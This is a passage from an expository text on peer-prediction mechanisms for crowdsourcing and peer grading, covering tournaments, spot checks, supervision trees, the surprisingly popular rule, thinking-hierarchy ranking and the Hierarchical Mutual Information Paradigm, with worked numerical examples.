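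A tournament applies the same idea to a crowd. The requester ranks workers by score and pays a prize fixed in advance for each rank. Nobody's pay is negative, and the requester knows the total bill before the work begins. Xu and colleagues build on a 2023 study by Zhang and Schoenebeck, which found that tournaments can motivate a given level of effort more cheaply than payments proportional to the score. But ranking can reward gambling. If only the winner gets a prize, a worker may gain by reporting in a way that makes her score more variable, even if it lowers her average. Zhang and Schoenebeck proposed adding noise to the scores to restore honest reporting, though Xu and colleagues note that this may weaken the incentive to work hard.

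### Spot-check equivalence

In a tournament, a scoring method motivates effort well if the effort shows clearly in the ranking. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two workers competing for one prize. Each chooses an effort level e, which costs her e². The quality of her answers averages e with a standard deviation of 1, and the scoring method adds noise with a standard deviation of σ. For both to choose an effort of 1, the prize must be

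4 × √(π(1 + σ²)).

This comes to 7.1 if the scores contain no noise and 14.2 if σ² is 3. Checking more tasks reduces the noise, so a smaller prize is enough.

Zhang and Schoenebeck measure this property by sensitivity, which is how fast a worker's average score rises with her effort, divided by the standard deviation of her score. Sensitivity is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so halving it doubles the prize. Burrell and Schoenebeck had proposed measurement integrity in 2021, which is the correlation between workers' scores and the true quality of their answers. They meant it as a test of fairness, but in this example it equals the sensitivity. Xu and colleagues prove that the two measures are linearly related in large crowds if quality and scores follow normal distributions and workers' scores are independent.

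Neither number is easy to interpret by itself, so Xu and colleagues convert each into a spot-check equivalence, which is the share of tasks that a requester would have to check against the truth to do as well as the peer-prediction score. An equivalence of 0 means the score is no better than checking nothing, and 1 means it is as good as checking everything.

The estimate comes from a simulation with 50 workers and 500 tasks. Each task had four possible answers and was given to five workers. At full effort, workers were right between 67% and 87% of the time, depending on the true answer. These rates came from a real crowdsourcing task. At zero effort, workers picked an answer at random, and partial effort mixed the two. Each worker's pay depended on how many others she outscored.

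At an effort level of 0.6, output agreement and the peer truth serum, which pays more for matching on rare answers, did better than checking 60% of the tasks. Correlated Agreement and two mutual-information payments did slightly worse than checking 50%. The mutual-information payments improved when each worker did more tasks, because the requester could estimate more accurately how the answers were related. Kong's determinant payment performed poorly because its scores were noisy. All the peer-prediction scores did worse when the whole crowd made little effort, since comparing a worker with careless peers reveals little about her.

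In the simulations behind these figures, workers always report what they observed, and idle workers guess independently. Idle workers therefore cannot match each other by grading on length or by giving the same answer every time, so output agreement can outperform other rules even though it is easy to exploit. If idle workers could grade on length, a worker whose peers did so would lower her score by reading, and the equivalence would fall to zero.

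Xu and colleagues' method for estimating sensitivity without trusted answers has the same problem. The requester replaces some of a worker's answers with random ones and measures how far her score drops. A large drop shows that the score penalises random answers, but a worker who saves effort by judging length doesn't answer at random, so the score may not penalise her.

### Letting workers check one another

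Checking even a small share of the answers can be a lot of work when the crowd is large. If a teaching assistant must check one student in four, a course with ten times as many students needs ten times as many checks. De Alfaro, Faella and their co-authors avoid this growth with a supervision tree. The supervisor checks only the workers in the top layer, whose answers are then used to check several workers each in the layer below, and so on down the tree. Everyone does the same kind of task. Each worker shares one task with the worker above her, without knowing which one, and is penalized if their answers differ.

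Suppose each student grades five essays and is the reference for five other students. Five layers then hold 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 students, and the assistant grades only five essays. Reading five essays takes effort worth 0.30. Students in the top layer are compared with an assistant who is right 90% of the time, so reading lowers their chance of a mismatch from 50% to 26%, and a penalty of 1.25 is enough to make them read. Students further down are compared with careful students who are right 80% of the time. Reading lowers their chance of a mismatch only to 32%, so the penalty must be 1.67, which is enough for every layer, however many there are.

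Top-layer students read because the assistant does. Second-layer students can work this out, so they read too, and the same reasoning applies to each layer below. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that with a large enough penalty, every equilibrium is truthful. The result allows workers to differ in ability, as long as they are good enough on average.

By the same reasoning, grading by length fails at every level if length is unrelated to quality. But the proof doesn't directly address shared signals, because it treats workers' mistakes as independent. The 2015 paper excludes easily observed signals by assuming that students can tell submissions apart only by quality. It argues that students would never agree on an arbitrary code, since those whose work received low grades would object, and that nobody had observed such collusion in CrowdGrader. This argument is reasonable for deliberate codes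 but less convincing for length, which students can use without agreeing to do so.

The tree gives a weaker guarantee than direct checks because honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. A student in the fifth layer has a reason to read only if she believes the students above her are reading too. She must also know which layer she is in. If the requester doesn't tell students their layer, each of the 3,905 has only about a 0.1% chance of being checked directly by the assistant, and giving everything the same grade becomes an equilibrium. Students don't need to know who is above or below them, and keeping that secret makes it harder for them to collude.

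### Checks in real courses

CrowdGrader's records provide some evidence that checks change behaviour. In one class of 83 students, the share who gave top marks to everything they graded rose to 60% by the thirteenth assignment. This share averaged 24.3% across 93 assignments in larger classes without instructor grading, compared with 11.3% across 31 assignments on which instructors or assistants also graded some submissions and the tool used their grades to score students.

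De Alfaro and colleagues go too far in concluding that collusion on unjustified top marks effectively ceased. When instructors reviewed submissions with top marks, their grades came within 10% of the top mark only 73% of the time. The comparison is also not randomised, since instructors chose whether to grade, and those who did may have run their courses differently in other ways.

Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown (2015), in *Mechanical TA*, describe a system much closer to the fixed-payment scheme. They used it for three years in a computer science course with about 70 students, who wrote weekly essays and each reviewed three by classmates. Students began under supervision, when assistants graded every essay they reviewed and also marked the reviews. Once a student's reviews were good enough, she became independent and automatically received full marks for each review unless an assistant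 checked it.

Assistants checked some essays at random. In the latest version, they also checked every essay with a grade of at least 80%, so that students could not avoid work by giving everyone high grades. An assistant who found a poor review could also go back and mark the student's earlier reviews, which raised the penalty for being caught without requiring more random checks.

By the end of the third year, every student had become independent. Assistants also gave higher marks to reviews by independent students than to those by supervised ones. This suggests that the system identified good reviewers, but it doesn't show that the checks kept them working, because there was no comparison class without checks. The system also let students practise on essays that assistants had already graded, and their accuracy improved as they practised.

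Data from the successor system suggest that the share of answers that must be checked may not be small. *Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown, 2024) describes four offerings of the course, each with 11 assignments and between 118 and 194 students. Assistants checked between 474 and 934 essays per offering. Even 474 is more than a fifth of the essays that the largest class could have written, though the counts of checked essays include those by students still under supervision.

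Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown think that checking enough essays to give students strong incentives could be very expensive. In the last two offerings, they therefore added a statistical model that estimates each student's effort and reliability from the grades given by her, her peers and the assistants. The model assumes that a lazy student gives every essay roughly the class average, so it could miss students who all graded by length. The assistants also concentrated their checks on essays with suspiciously high grades or large disagreements between reviewers. Students who all graded by length would rarely disagree, so the system would depend on its other checks and the practice essays to catch them.

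## The assumption that experts can predict what novices will say

A requester who has no trusted answers needs another way to distinguish signals that took effort or expertise from those that didn't. Kong and Schoenebeck use what workers know about each other. They assume that workers with more effort or expertise know the beliefs of workers with less. Someone who has looked up the answer and found Maine also knows that most people will write Florida, while someone who guesses Florida has no reason to think of Maine. Prelec makes a more cautious claim in Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, that experts know what non-experts will think in most cases.

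### The hierarchical information structure

In Kong and Schoenebeck's model, each task has attributes, such as an essay's quality, writing and length. A method is a way of examining the task that gives the worker a possibly inaccurate signal about those attributes. Two workers who use the same method on the same essay can get different signals, but both have the same probability of getting each signal.

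One method ranks above another if a worker cannot perform it without also performing the other. In the example, which has ten graders, a student cannot judge an essay's quality without reading it, and while reading she notices the writing and the length, so quality ranks above writing, and writing above length. A worker expends only the effort that her highest method requires, and gets the signals from the methods below it with no extra effort. A higher method never takes less effort than a lower one, though the effort differs between workers.

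| Graders | Effort to judge length | Effort to judge writing | Effort to judge quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two low-cost graders | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Eight high-cost graders | 1 | 4 | 10 |

Mathematicians call such a ranking a partial order because it can leave some pairs unranked. For example, a grader can check an essay's arithmetic without checking its references, and vice versa, so neither task ranks above the other.

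The formal requirement that experts "know the beliefs" of less informed workers is weaker than it sounds. A careful reader forms her own impression of the writing, which matches another student's impression 82% of the time. If a student has judged only the writing and likes it, she can estimate a 60% chance that a careful reader will approve of the essay. A student who has also judged the quality has all the first student's information and more, so she can refine that figure to 65% if she approves of the quality and 52% if she doesn't.

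Gao and colleagues' impossibility theorems depend on swapping two signals that look alike to the requester, such as quality and handwriting. The hierarchy rules out this swap if the requester asks for more than one verdict per essay. Kong and Schoenebeck suggest asking students for their own grade and letting them also report the grades the essay would get if judged only on its grammar, its thesis statement or its author's name. Careful readers can supply all of these grades, while skimmers can supply the more superficial ones but can only guess at quality from what they saw at a glance. The requester can then pay separately for the information that the higher signal adds to the lower ones.

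### Other ways to model expertise

Most models of expertise leave out the shared mistakes that make signals that take little effort to obtain a problem. Dawid and Skene published the best-known model in 1979. Their algorithm estimates the true answers from the workers' reports, uses those estimates to calculate how often each worker errs, gives the reliable workers more weight, and repeats until the estimates settle. The model assumes that, for a given true answer, workers make mistakes independently. Kong and Schoenebeck object that less expertise in such models only makes a signal noisier, whereas in practice it can bias many workers in the same direction.

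Suppose eight students grade a large set of essays by their writing, while two read carefully and grade by quality. The eight agree with one another far more than with the other two, and their remaining disagreements look like independent errors. Dawid and Skene's algorithm would therefore infer true grades that reflect the writing. It would estimate that the eight are 90% accurate and the other two only 62%.

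In 2017, Agarwal and co-authors proposed a payment method for workers whose error patterns differ, such as strict and lenient graders. The requester groups workers who report in similar ways and accounts for these groups when comparing answers. The requester can learn from this that two groups grade differently, but not which of them knows more.

Experts and non-experts can also differ in the form of what they know. *Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds* (Han, Ruan and colleagues, 2021) considers a requester who wants to predict tomorrow's weather. Experts can put a probability on sunshine, while non-experts can say only whether sun or rain is more likely. Asking everyone for a probability forces non-experts to invent one, and asking everyone to choose between sun and rain loses the experts' finer judgement. Han and colleagues let workers choose the format and design payments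 under which nobody gains by choosing one that doesn't match their information.

An "expert" in this model has a finer signal, but not necessarily a more accurate one. In Han and colleagues' example, a bad doctor may know less about a child's health than a good mother. Their payments also require the requester to know how each group's signals relate to the truth, and they assume that workers' signals are independent once the truth is fixed. A popular wrong answer such as Florida doesn't fit that assumption well, and the model doesn't imply that experts can foresee it.

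### Choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted

Prelec and colleagues collect an answer and a forecast from each person, as the Bayesian Truth Serum does, but use them to choose an answer. They pick the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that is more popular than people predicted on average.

In the truth-serum example, 20% of the workers wrote Maine, but the simple average of everyone's forecasts for it is only 8%, so the rule picks Maine.

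To see why the rule should work, suppose that 90% of people would call Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania if it were, and 60% would if it weren't. If people know both figures but not which case is true, their forecasts all lie between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so the actual share is close to 60%. That is below the average forecast, so the rule correctly picks "no".

Votes and confidence alone are not enough to identify the correct answer. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which ideal reasoners vote in the same proportions and with the same confidence, although the correct answers differ.

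| | Is Philadelphia the capital? | Is Columbia the capital? |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average forecast of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Only the forecasts distinguish the two questions. The proof relies on the strong assumption that even forecasters who vote wrongly know how the votes would divide in each case. Kong and Schoenebeck require such knowledge only of better-informed people, and only about those who know less. They also let workers choose how much effort to put in, whereas Prelec and colleagues take people's information as given.

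Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It did best on state capitals, where it made 48% fewer errors in three groups of 32 to 51 people, most of them students at leading universities. It also helped with pricing modern art. For a work worth $100,000, an average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but the majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Each of them knew that expensive works are rare and so leaned towards a low price, and a vote counted that shared knowledge many times over. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

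The rule reduced errors by only 14% on general-knowledge questions answered by 39 Mechanical Turk workers. The average forecast of others' answers was between 40% and 60% for 81% of these questions, compared with 22% of the questions in the other studies. The workers apparently had little idea what others would say, so the rule had few chances to overturn the majority. The study differed from the others in both its participants and its questions, so either could be the reason.

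The rule has worked less well for future events, where nobody can look up the answer. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, compared the rule with majority voting on sports and elections. The table shows the number of correct predictions, with a tie counted as half.

| Events | People included | Majority | Surprisingly popular |
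|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 116.5 | 111 |
| 216 football games | Top scorers on a football quiz | 127.5 | 130 |
| 110 election races | All online workers | 87 | 88 |
| 110 election races | Self-described experts | 85 | 79 |
| 110 election races | Top scorers on a politics quiz | 87.5 | 91 |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly well-informed fans | 306.5 | 313 |

Rutchick and colleagues conclude that the rule yields the most accurate predictions when the people making them are knowledgeable. Their results fit this, but the advantages are only 2.5 games, 3.5 races and 6.5 games, which could easily be luck. People who merely called themselves experts did worse with the rule than with a simple vote.

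In one football game covered in Lee, Danileiko and Vi's *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method"*, people expected 20% of the others to pick the Cleveland Browns over the Pittsburgh Steelers, and 22% did, so the rule picked the Browns, who lost. In a crowd of 50, two percentage points is one vote. Over the whole season, the rule predicted 170 of 256 games correctly, slightly fewer than the most common pick among media experts did.

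With more than two possible answers, several can be more popular than predicted. Prelec and colleagues have a more elaborate formula for this case, but it requires that the people who vote for an answer believe in it more strongly than anyone else does. In their counterexample, one group gives the correct answer a 40% chance and votes for it. Another group gives it 45% but votes for a different answer, which it gives 55%. Because the second group gives the correct answer a higher probability, the formula would follow that group's vote and choose wrongly. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) argues more generally that the rule works only for a narrow set of information patterns. Very small groups are also a problem, because two experts' predictions of each other's recommendations often cannot settle which of them is right, according to *Robust Decision Aggregation with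 Second-order Information* (2023).

### Ranking answers by who predicts whom

Kong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*, tested an assumption closer to Kong and Schoenebeck's. They asked people open questions, both for their own answer and for what they thought others would answer. Participants didn't have to estimate percentages or choose from a list, which could give the answer away. In their model, people can imagine the reasoning of those at their own level or below, but not of those above.

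One question was how many times a circle revolves as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The popular answer is 3, the ratio of the two circumferences, but the correct answer is 4. The three most informative rows of the results are below.

| Answer given | People | Predicted that others would say 4 | Predicted 3 | Predicted 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | – | 11 | 0 |
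| 3 | 134 | 4 | – | 28 |
| 6 | 27 | 0 | 13 | – |

The algorithm tries every possible ranking of the answers. For each one, it squares the numbers in the cells where people predicted an answer ranked below their own, then adds the squares. It selects the ranking with the highest total. Putting 4 first, 3 second and 6 third gives 11² + 0² + 28² = 905, while the best ranking with 3 at the top gives 800. The algorithm therefore ranks 4 first, although more than eight times as many people answered 3.

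Kong and colleagues asked 152 questions in four subjects, and between 28 and 298 people answered each questionnaire. The table shows how often the top answer was correct.

| Subject | Questions | Ranking algorithm | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35 | 29 | 24 |
| Positions in the board game Go | 30 | 28 | 23 |
| General knowledge | 44 | 41 | 35 |
| Pronunciation of Chinese characters | 43 | 36 | 34 |
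| Total | 152 | 134 | 116 |

The algorithm was right on 88% of the questions and the most common answer on 76%, so the algorithm made half as many errors as voting. It did this without any information about who the experts were. The gain was small for pronunciation. Kong and colleagues also measured how well their model fitted the responses to each question, and it fitted better where the algorithm was right. A requester could treat a poor fit as a warning that the algorithm's answer may be wrong.

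In the most lopsided case, 82 people named the river between China and North Korea. Seventy-four wrote the Yalu, and three gave the full answer, the Yalu and the Tumen. All three predicted that others would write the Yalu, and none of the 74 predicted the full answer. The method couldn't have found experts much rarer than this, because the researchers dropped any answer that 3% or fewer of the respondents gave. Because the algorithm uses raw numbers, stray guesses can also outweigh the predictions of a few experts. In the circle question, four of the people who answered 3 predicted that others would answer 4, which is correct. If only five people had known the answer and three of them had predicted 3, the algorithm would have ranked 3 above 4.

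Some wrong rankings came from questions that none of the respondents could answer, and others from questions where people know one another's answers and still disagree. Asked which Chinese dynasty first called its ruler "Wang", 28 people said Zhou and 23 gave the correct answer, Shang. Twelve of the Zhou group predicted Shang and nine of the Shang group predicted Zhou, so the algorithm ranked Zhou first. The three earliest dynasties are usually mentioned together, so a person needs no expertise to guess that others will name one of them. Kong and colleagues expect the same problem with yes-or-no questions and think the surprisingly popular rule may suit those better.

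These experiments do not test incentives. Most participants received a flat payment. The Go players earned more for correct answers, but nobody could earn more by moving an answer up the ranking. Kong and colleagues suspect that their method is easier to manipulate than a vote, because a group that wants its answer ranked first only has to give that answer and predict that others will give the popular one.

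### Specialists, secret codes and the curse of knowledge

The assumption is least convincing when expertise cannot be ranked on a single scale. Suppose a statistician and a historian review the same paper. The statistician finds an invalid test, the historian finds a misread source, and neither can predict the other's objection. Kong and Schoenebeck's partial order allows for this because it can place both specialists above an ordinary reader without ranking one above the other. Their payments then require at least two willing workers in each specialty, so that each can be compared with a fellow specialist.

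The thinking-hierarchy algorithm has to rank one answer first. If neither group predicts the other's answer, both rankings fit equally well, and the algorithm chooses the more popular answer. But if even one historian predicts the statisticians' answer by luck, the algorithm ranks the historians' answer first.

Experts may also fail to foresee the crudest mistakes. In another of Kong and colleagues' questions, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a taxi was blue, in a city where 85% of taxis are green. The correct probability that it was blue is 41%, but the most common answer was 80%. People who answered 41% predicted the answer of 80%, but not the rarer answers of 12% and 20%. People who answered 80% did predict those rarer answers. The researchers suggest that there may have been too few experts to produce every prediction, or that people struggle to imagine reasoning very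 different from their own. Their model allows such gaps, while Kong and Schoenebeck's requires people at the top level to know everything below it.

Kong and Schoenebeck concede that their assumption may fail if workers agree to report something irrelevant, such as the third letter of the third word. An honest reader can see that letter but doesn't know about the agreement, so she can't predict what the others will report. The hierarchy therefore protects better against shortcuts that workers find independently, such as length, than against collusion.

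People who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it, an obstacle psychologists call the "curse of knowledge". In 1989, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber asked people who had seen companies' actual earnings to predict the estimates of people who had not. The predictions leaned towards the actual figures, even though the predictors had a financial incentive to ignore those figures. Trading in a market reduced the bias by about half. Hinds reported in 1999 that experts were worse than people with moderate experience at predicting how long beginners would take to do a task. The experts underestimated the time, and techniques meant to correct this did not help them.

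Later work suggests that the size of the bias depends on the task. In 2014, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt ran seven experiments on how adults reason about other people's false beliefs and found a much smaller effect than an influential 2007 study had reported. The thinking-hierarchy results are also fairly encouraging. In the circle question, 11 of the 16 people with the right answer predicted the popular mistake. People who solve a trick question have often been tempted by the wrong answer themselves, whereas Hinds's experts may have long forgotten what it was like to be a beginner. However, Kong and colleagues chose the circle question to illustrate a success, so it may not be typical.

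These methods can still work when experts have a mild curse of knowledge. In the Maine example, the geographers can overestimate how many people share their knowledge, and the surprisingly popular rule will still choose Maine as long as they forecast less than 80% for it. Above that, the average forecast for Maine exceeds the actual 20%, and the rule picks Florida. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, treat skill at predicting others' responses as a sign of expertise and propose using it to find good forecasters who have no track record.

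For tasks such as grading, a requester can rely less on experts to imagine what novices would say. A student could record her first impression of an essay before a proper reading gives her knowledge that would bias it. Kong and Schoenebeck instead suggest giving some graders only 15 seconds per essay. Their grades show what a hurried reader would say, so careful readers don't have to predict it.

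## Paying only for what each level of expertise adds

When workers report on an essay's length, writing and quality separately, a requester can pay a different rate for each report. Kong and Schoenebeck's 2018 paper proposes a scheme for this, the Hierarchical Mutual Information Paradigm. At each level of the hierarchy, it pays a worker for the information her reports give about a peer's signal beyond what can be learned from the peers' lower-level signals. A student who has judged only the writing earns little at the quality level, because the peers' own reports on the writing already contain most of what she knows.

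### From one payment to one for each level

The scheme extends the mutual information paradigm from Kong and Schoenebeck's 2016 paper, in which a worker either makes a full effort or learns nothing useful. The obvious way to handle several levels is to pay for the mutual information between everything a worker reports and everything a careful peer reports, but in the essay model, reading for quality would then add only about 1% to a student's pay, as calculated earlier.

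Shannon's mutual information obeys a chain rule, which splits the careful reader's total into one term for each level:

0.9305 = 0.6931 + 0.2259 + 0.0115.

The terms measure what her reports tell about the peer's length signal, about the peer's writing signal given the length, and about the peer's quality signal given both. The plain payment gives all three the same weight. Kong and Schoenebeck let the requester choose a coefficient α_m for each level m, which can be zero but not negative, and pay

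Σ α_m × MI( her reports ; peer's signal at m | peers' signals below m ).

The sum runs over the levels that at least one other worker has reported. Workers may leave any level blank, and the requester can use different peers for different levels.

The formula also works with other measures of mutual information. For any convex function f with f(1) = 0, one can define

MI(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) × f( P(x)P(y) / P(x, y) ).

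Setting f(t) = −ln t gives Shannon's form, and setting f(t) = |t − 1| gives the total-variation form. The incentives depend on the data-processing inequality, which all of these measures satisfy. The chain rule holds only for Shannon's form, but the payment formula does not require it.

A requester cannot run this scheme as it stands, because the payment formula requires probability distributions and the requester has only the workers' reports. Kong and Schoenebeck call this "wishful thinking" and present the paradigm as a guide for designing mechanisms. Paying workers an unbiased estimate of the formula's value would keep the same incentives, but Shannon mutual information has no unbiased estimator from any fixed number of tasks. Aznag and colleagues prove the same for every mutual information derived from a proper scoring rule. The payments in the following example are therefore what workers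 would earn if the requester knew all the distributions.

### Ten graders and one essay

In the essay model, ten graders judge one essay. Two of them need 1, 2 and 5 units of effort to reach the length, writing and quality levels of expertise, and the other eight need 1, 4 and 10.

The table shows how much a grader's reports tell about each of a careful peer's signals, given the peer's lower-level signals.

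| What the grader judges | Peer's length | Peer's writing, given length | Peer's quality, given both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, writing and quality | 0.6931 | 0.2259 | 0.0115 | 0.9305 |
| Length and writing | 0.6931 | 0.2218 | 0.0041 | 0.9190 |
| Length only | 0.6931 | 0 | 0 | 0.6931 |

Reading for quality multiplies the total by 1.01 but the quality term by 2.8. It also raises the writing term slightly, because a grader who finds the content good has more reason to think a peer liked the prose.

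The figure of 0.0041 is above zero because the peer's impression of the writing is sometimes wrong, and a second impression helps to correct it. Knowing only that the peer liked the writing, we would put the chance that he also approved of the quality at 59.6%. A grader who has judged only the writing, and liked it, can raise this forecast to 61.7%. A grader who has also judged the quality can forecast 66.0% if she approves of it and 54.8% if she doesn't. The requester wants to pay for the improvement that comes from judging the quality.

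### Choosing the coefficients

The requester wants the two low-cost graders to read for quality at the lowest total cost. Write V_q, V_w and V_l for what a grader earns by judging all three attributes, by stopping at the writing, and by stopping at the length:

V_q = 0.6931 α_l + 0.2259 α_w + 0.0115 α_q

V_w = 0.6931 α_l + 0.2218 α_w + 0.0041 α_q

V_l = 0.6931 α_l.

A low-cost grader reads for quality if V_q − 5 is greater than V_w − 2, V_l − 1 and 0, where 0 is what she gets by doing nothing. The total cost also includes what the eight high-cost graders earn, which depends on the level they choose. For each level they might choose, the conditions and the total cost are linear in the coefficients, so the requester can solve one linear program per level and use the cheapest solution.

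Kong and Schoenebeck's solution sets α_l close to zero, α_w to 0.5562 and α_q to 423.8571. The small positive α_l gives graders a reason to report the length. If we ignore α_l, the payments are as follows.

| What the grader judges | Pay for writing | Pay for quality | Total pay | Low-cost grader, after effort | High-cost grader, after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.13 | 4.87 | 5.00 | 0 | −5.00 |
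| Length and writing | 0.12 | 1.74 | 1.86 | −0.14 | −2.14 |
| Length only | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two low-cost graders read carefully and earn 5 each, while the other eight do nothing and earn nothing. The total payment is 10, plus a small amount to make the low-cost graders prefer working to doing nothing. No scheme with voluntary participation can get two careful readings for less, because workers leave if their expected pay does not cover their effort, as Xu and colleagues note in their own model.

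Other coefficients reach the same total. For instance, the requester could pay for quality alone, with α_q at about 435. A careful grader would again earn 5, and one who stopped at the writing would earn 1.78. Any coefficients work if careful reading pays 5, stopping at the writing pays no more than 2, and stopping at the length pays no more than 1.

Whether a grader reads or skims depends almost entirely on α_q. Raising α_w by 1 adds 0.2259 to a careful grader's pay and 0.2218 to a skimmer's, which hardly changes the difference between them. Raising α_q by 1 adds 0.0074 to the difference, so α_q has to be about 405 to make up for the 3 extra units of effort that reading takes.

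### The cost of paying for everything equally

The plain payment would cost about 2,400 in this example, going by Kong and Schoenebeck's figures, though they don't calculate the total themselves. It uses the multiplier of about 261 from the earlier calculation for all three levels, so a careful low-cost grader earns 242.7. The high-cost graders judge the writing but don't read for quality, which would bring them only 3 more points for 6 more units of effort. They earn 239.7 each for effort worth 4.

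| Payment rule | Each low-cost grader receives | Each high-cost grader receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coefficient for all levels | 242.7 for reading carefully | 239.7 for judging the writing | about 2,400 |
| One coefficient, with an entry fee of 237.7 | 5 for reading carefully | 0, and stays away | 10 |
| A coefficient for each level | 5 for reading carefully | 0, and does nothing | 10 |

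An entry fee removes the whole difference in cost. If every grader has to pay 237.7 points to take part, the low-cost graders keep 5 points each, and the high-cost graders stay away because they would end up 2 points short of covering their effort. So the advantage of separate coefficients in this example is that the requester doesn't have to charge anyone.

That advantage matters in crowdsourcing, where workers will not pay in advance. The fee also has to be very accurate, because everybody leaves above 237.7 and all eight high-cost graders join below 235.7. At a fee of 235, the total cost is already about 53. With separate coefficients, the requester has much more room for error in their size. Multiplying them by any number between 1 and 2 still gets careful work from the two low-cost graders and nothing from the rest, at a total cost between 10 and 20.

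### Prudent strategies and potent coefficients

The payments in the tables assume that a careful peer has reported every level honestly. Kong and Schoenebeck call a worker's pay under this assumption her "amount of information". In the example, this amount is 5.00 for a worker who judges quality, 1.86 for one who stops at the writing, and almost nothing for one who stops at the length.

A prudent worker chooses the level at which the amount of information exceeds her effort by the most, then honestly reports everything she has learned. With Kong and Schoenebeck's coefficients, a prudent grader reads the essay if the work takes her little effort and does nothing if it takes her a lot.

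The coefficients are potent if at least two workers would prudently choose to work at the top level, or at least two in each specialty if several specialties share that level. Kong and Schoenebeck argue that a requester can always find potent coefficients by making the top one large enough and setting the others close to zero. This assumes that work at the top level adds some information. If careful reading gave a worker no information about a peer's verdict beyond what the writing gave, no coefficient would make careful reading worthwhile.

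A mechanism is also called potent if a worker who believes that everyone else is prudent does best by being prudent too. A mechanism has a separate property, dominant truthfulness, if a worker can get the highest payoff by working at one level throughout and honestly reporting what she learned, whatever the others do.

A worker can be truthful without making any effort. A grader who has not opened the essay has no signals to conceal, so leaving every level blank counts as an honest report. This definition suits the scheme because the eight high-cost graders are supposed to stay silent, and would have to guess if the requester forced them to grade. A flat fee also counts as dominantly truthful under this definition, but a separate condition, potency, rules it out.

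### Theorem 3.7

By Kong and Schoenebeck's Theorem 3.7, the paradigm is dominantly truthful for any convex function f, and it is also potent if the coefficients are potent.

The proof of dominant truthfulness holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, however lazy or dishonest, which fixes the distribution of the peers' reports at every level. Ann's reports are a garbling of her signals, whether she reports them as they are, changes them, drops some or adds random ones. By the data-processing inequality, garbling can't increase the information her reports give about a peer's report. The same is true of information conditional on lower-level reports, because the inequality holds for each combination of those reports and therefore for the average over them. Each term in her pay is therefore as large as possible when she reports everything honestly, and since no coefficient is negative, her total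 pay is too.

Dominant truthfulness also requires that Ann cannot gain by mixing levels, for instance by reading half of a pile of essays, skimming the rest and claiming to have read them all. Because of convexity, a mixture of two kinds of reports is at most as informative about a peer's report as the two kinds are on average, so mixing can't be better for her than both of the levels it combines. With the coefficients above, a low-cost grader who mixes half and half earns at most 3.43 per essay, the average of 5.00 and 1.86, while her effort averages 3.5.

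Suppose that the coefficients are potent and that everyone except Ann is prudent. At least two workers find top-level work worthwhile, so at least one worker other than Ann has honestly reported the top level and everything below it. Every term of the formula therefore includes an honest peer's signal. By the first half of the proof, the most Ann can earn at any level is her amount of information there. She does best by choosing the level where this exceeds her effort by the most, which is the definition of prudence.

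The theorem also applies when experts withhold information rather than effort. Suppose a requester sets many yes-or-no questions on which the popular answer is wrong 30% of the time, and experts know both the popular answer and the right one. If an expert gives the popular answer at both levels, her reports don't help predict another expert's answer once the popular answer is known, so she earns nothing at the top level. If she reports both answers honestly, the top-level term is 0.61, which is the uncertainty that remains about the right answer once the popular one is known. Because she already knows the right answer, reporting it takes no extra effort, and any positive coefficient on the top-level term is enough to make her do so.

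### When nobody else reads

If only one grader reads for quality, she has no peer at that level, so the quality term drops out of her pay. With the coefficients above, she earns at most 0.13 for effort worth 5, and only if someone else has reported on the writing. A lone geographer who knows about Maine is in the same position. The scheme rewards expertise only when at least two workers share it.

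With exactly two careful graders, each one's pay depends on the other grading carefully. If one is ill or has misjudged how long the reading takes, the other loses nearly everything she would have earned, so a requester would be wise to aim for more than two. How the requester assigns essays also matters. All ten graders judge the same essay in the example, but if the requester drew three graders at random for each essay, the three would include both low-cost graders for only about one essay in 15.

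When everyone does nothing, all payments are zero and nobody gains by being the only one to work, so this is an equilibrium. With the cheapest coefficients, low-cost graders are exactly as well off in this equilibrium as in the one where they read, because their pay for reading only just covers their effort.

### How this fits with the impossibility theorems

Gao and colleagues' impossibility theorems apply to universal mechanisms, which a requester can run without knowing how the signals are distributed. The proofs swap the roles of two signals, such as quality and handwriting, while keeping the payment formula the same.

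Kong and Schoenebeck give up universality by requiring the requester to know how the signals rank or to learn the ranking from a large number of tasks. The payment formula then puts quality and handwriting at different levels with different coefficients, and the requester pays only for the information that quality adds beyond handwriting. If the requester wanted handwriting instead, the formula would change too, so swapping quality and handwriting would no longer leave everything the same.

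Zhang and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on workers who copy from language models, also drop the premise, but in a different way. They need no ranking, but the requester must have samples of the low-effort signal to compare with the workers' answers.

To set potent coefficients, the requester needs to know the conditional information at each level and the effort each level takes, in addition to the ranking. Otherwise, the requester has to choose a very large top coefficient and hope it is large enough.

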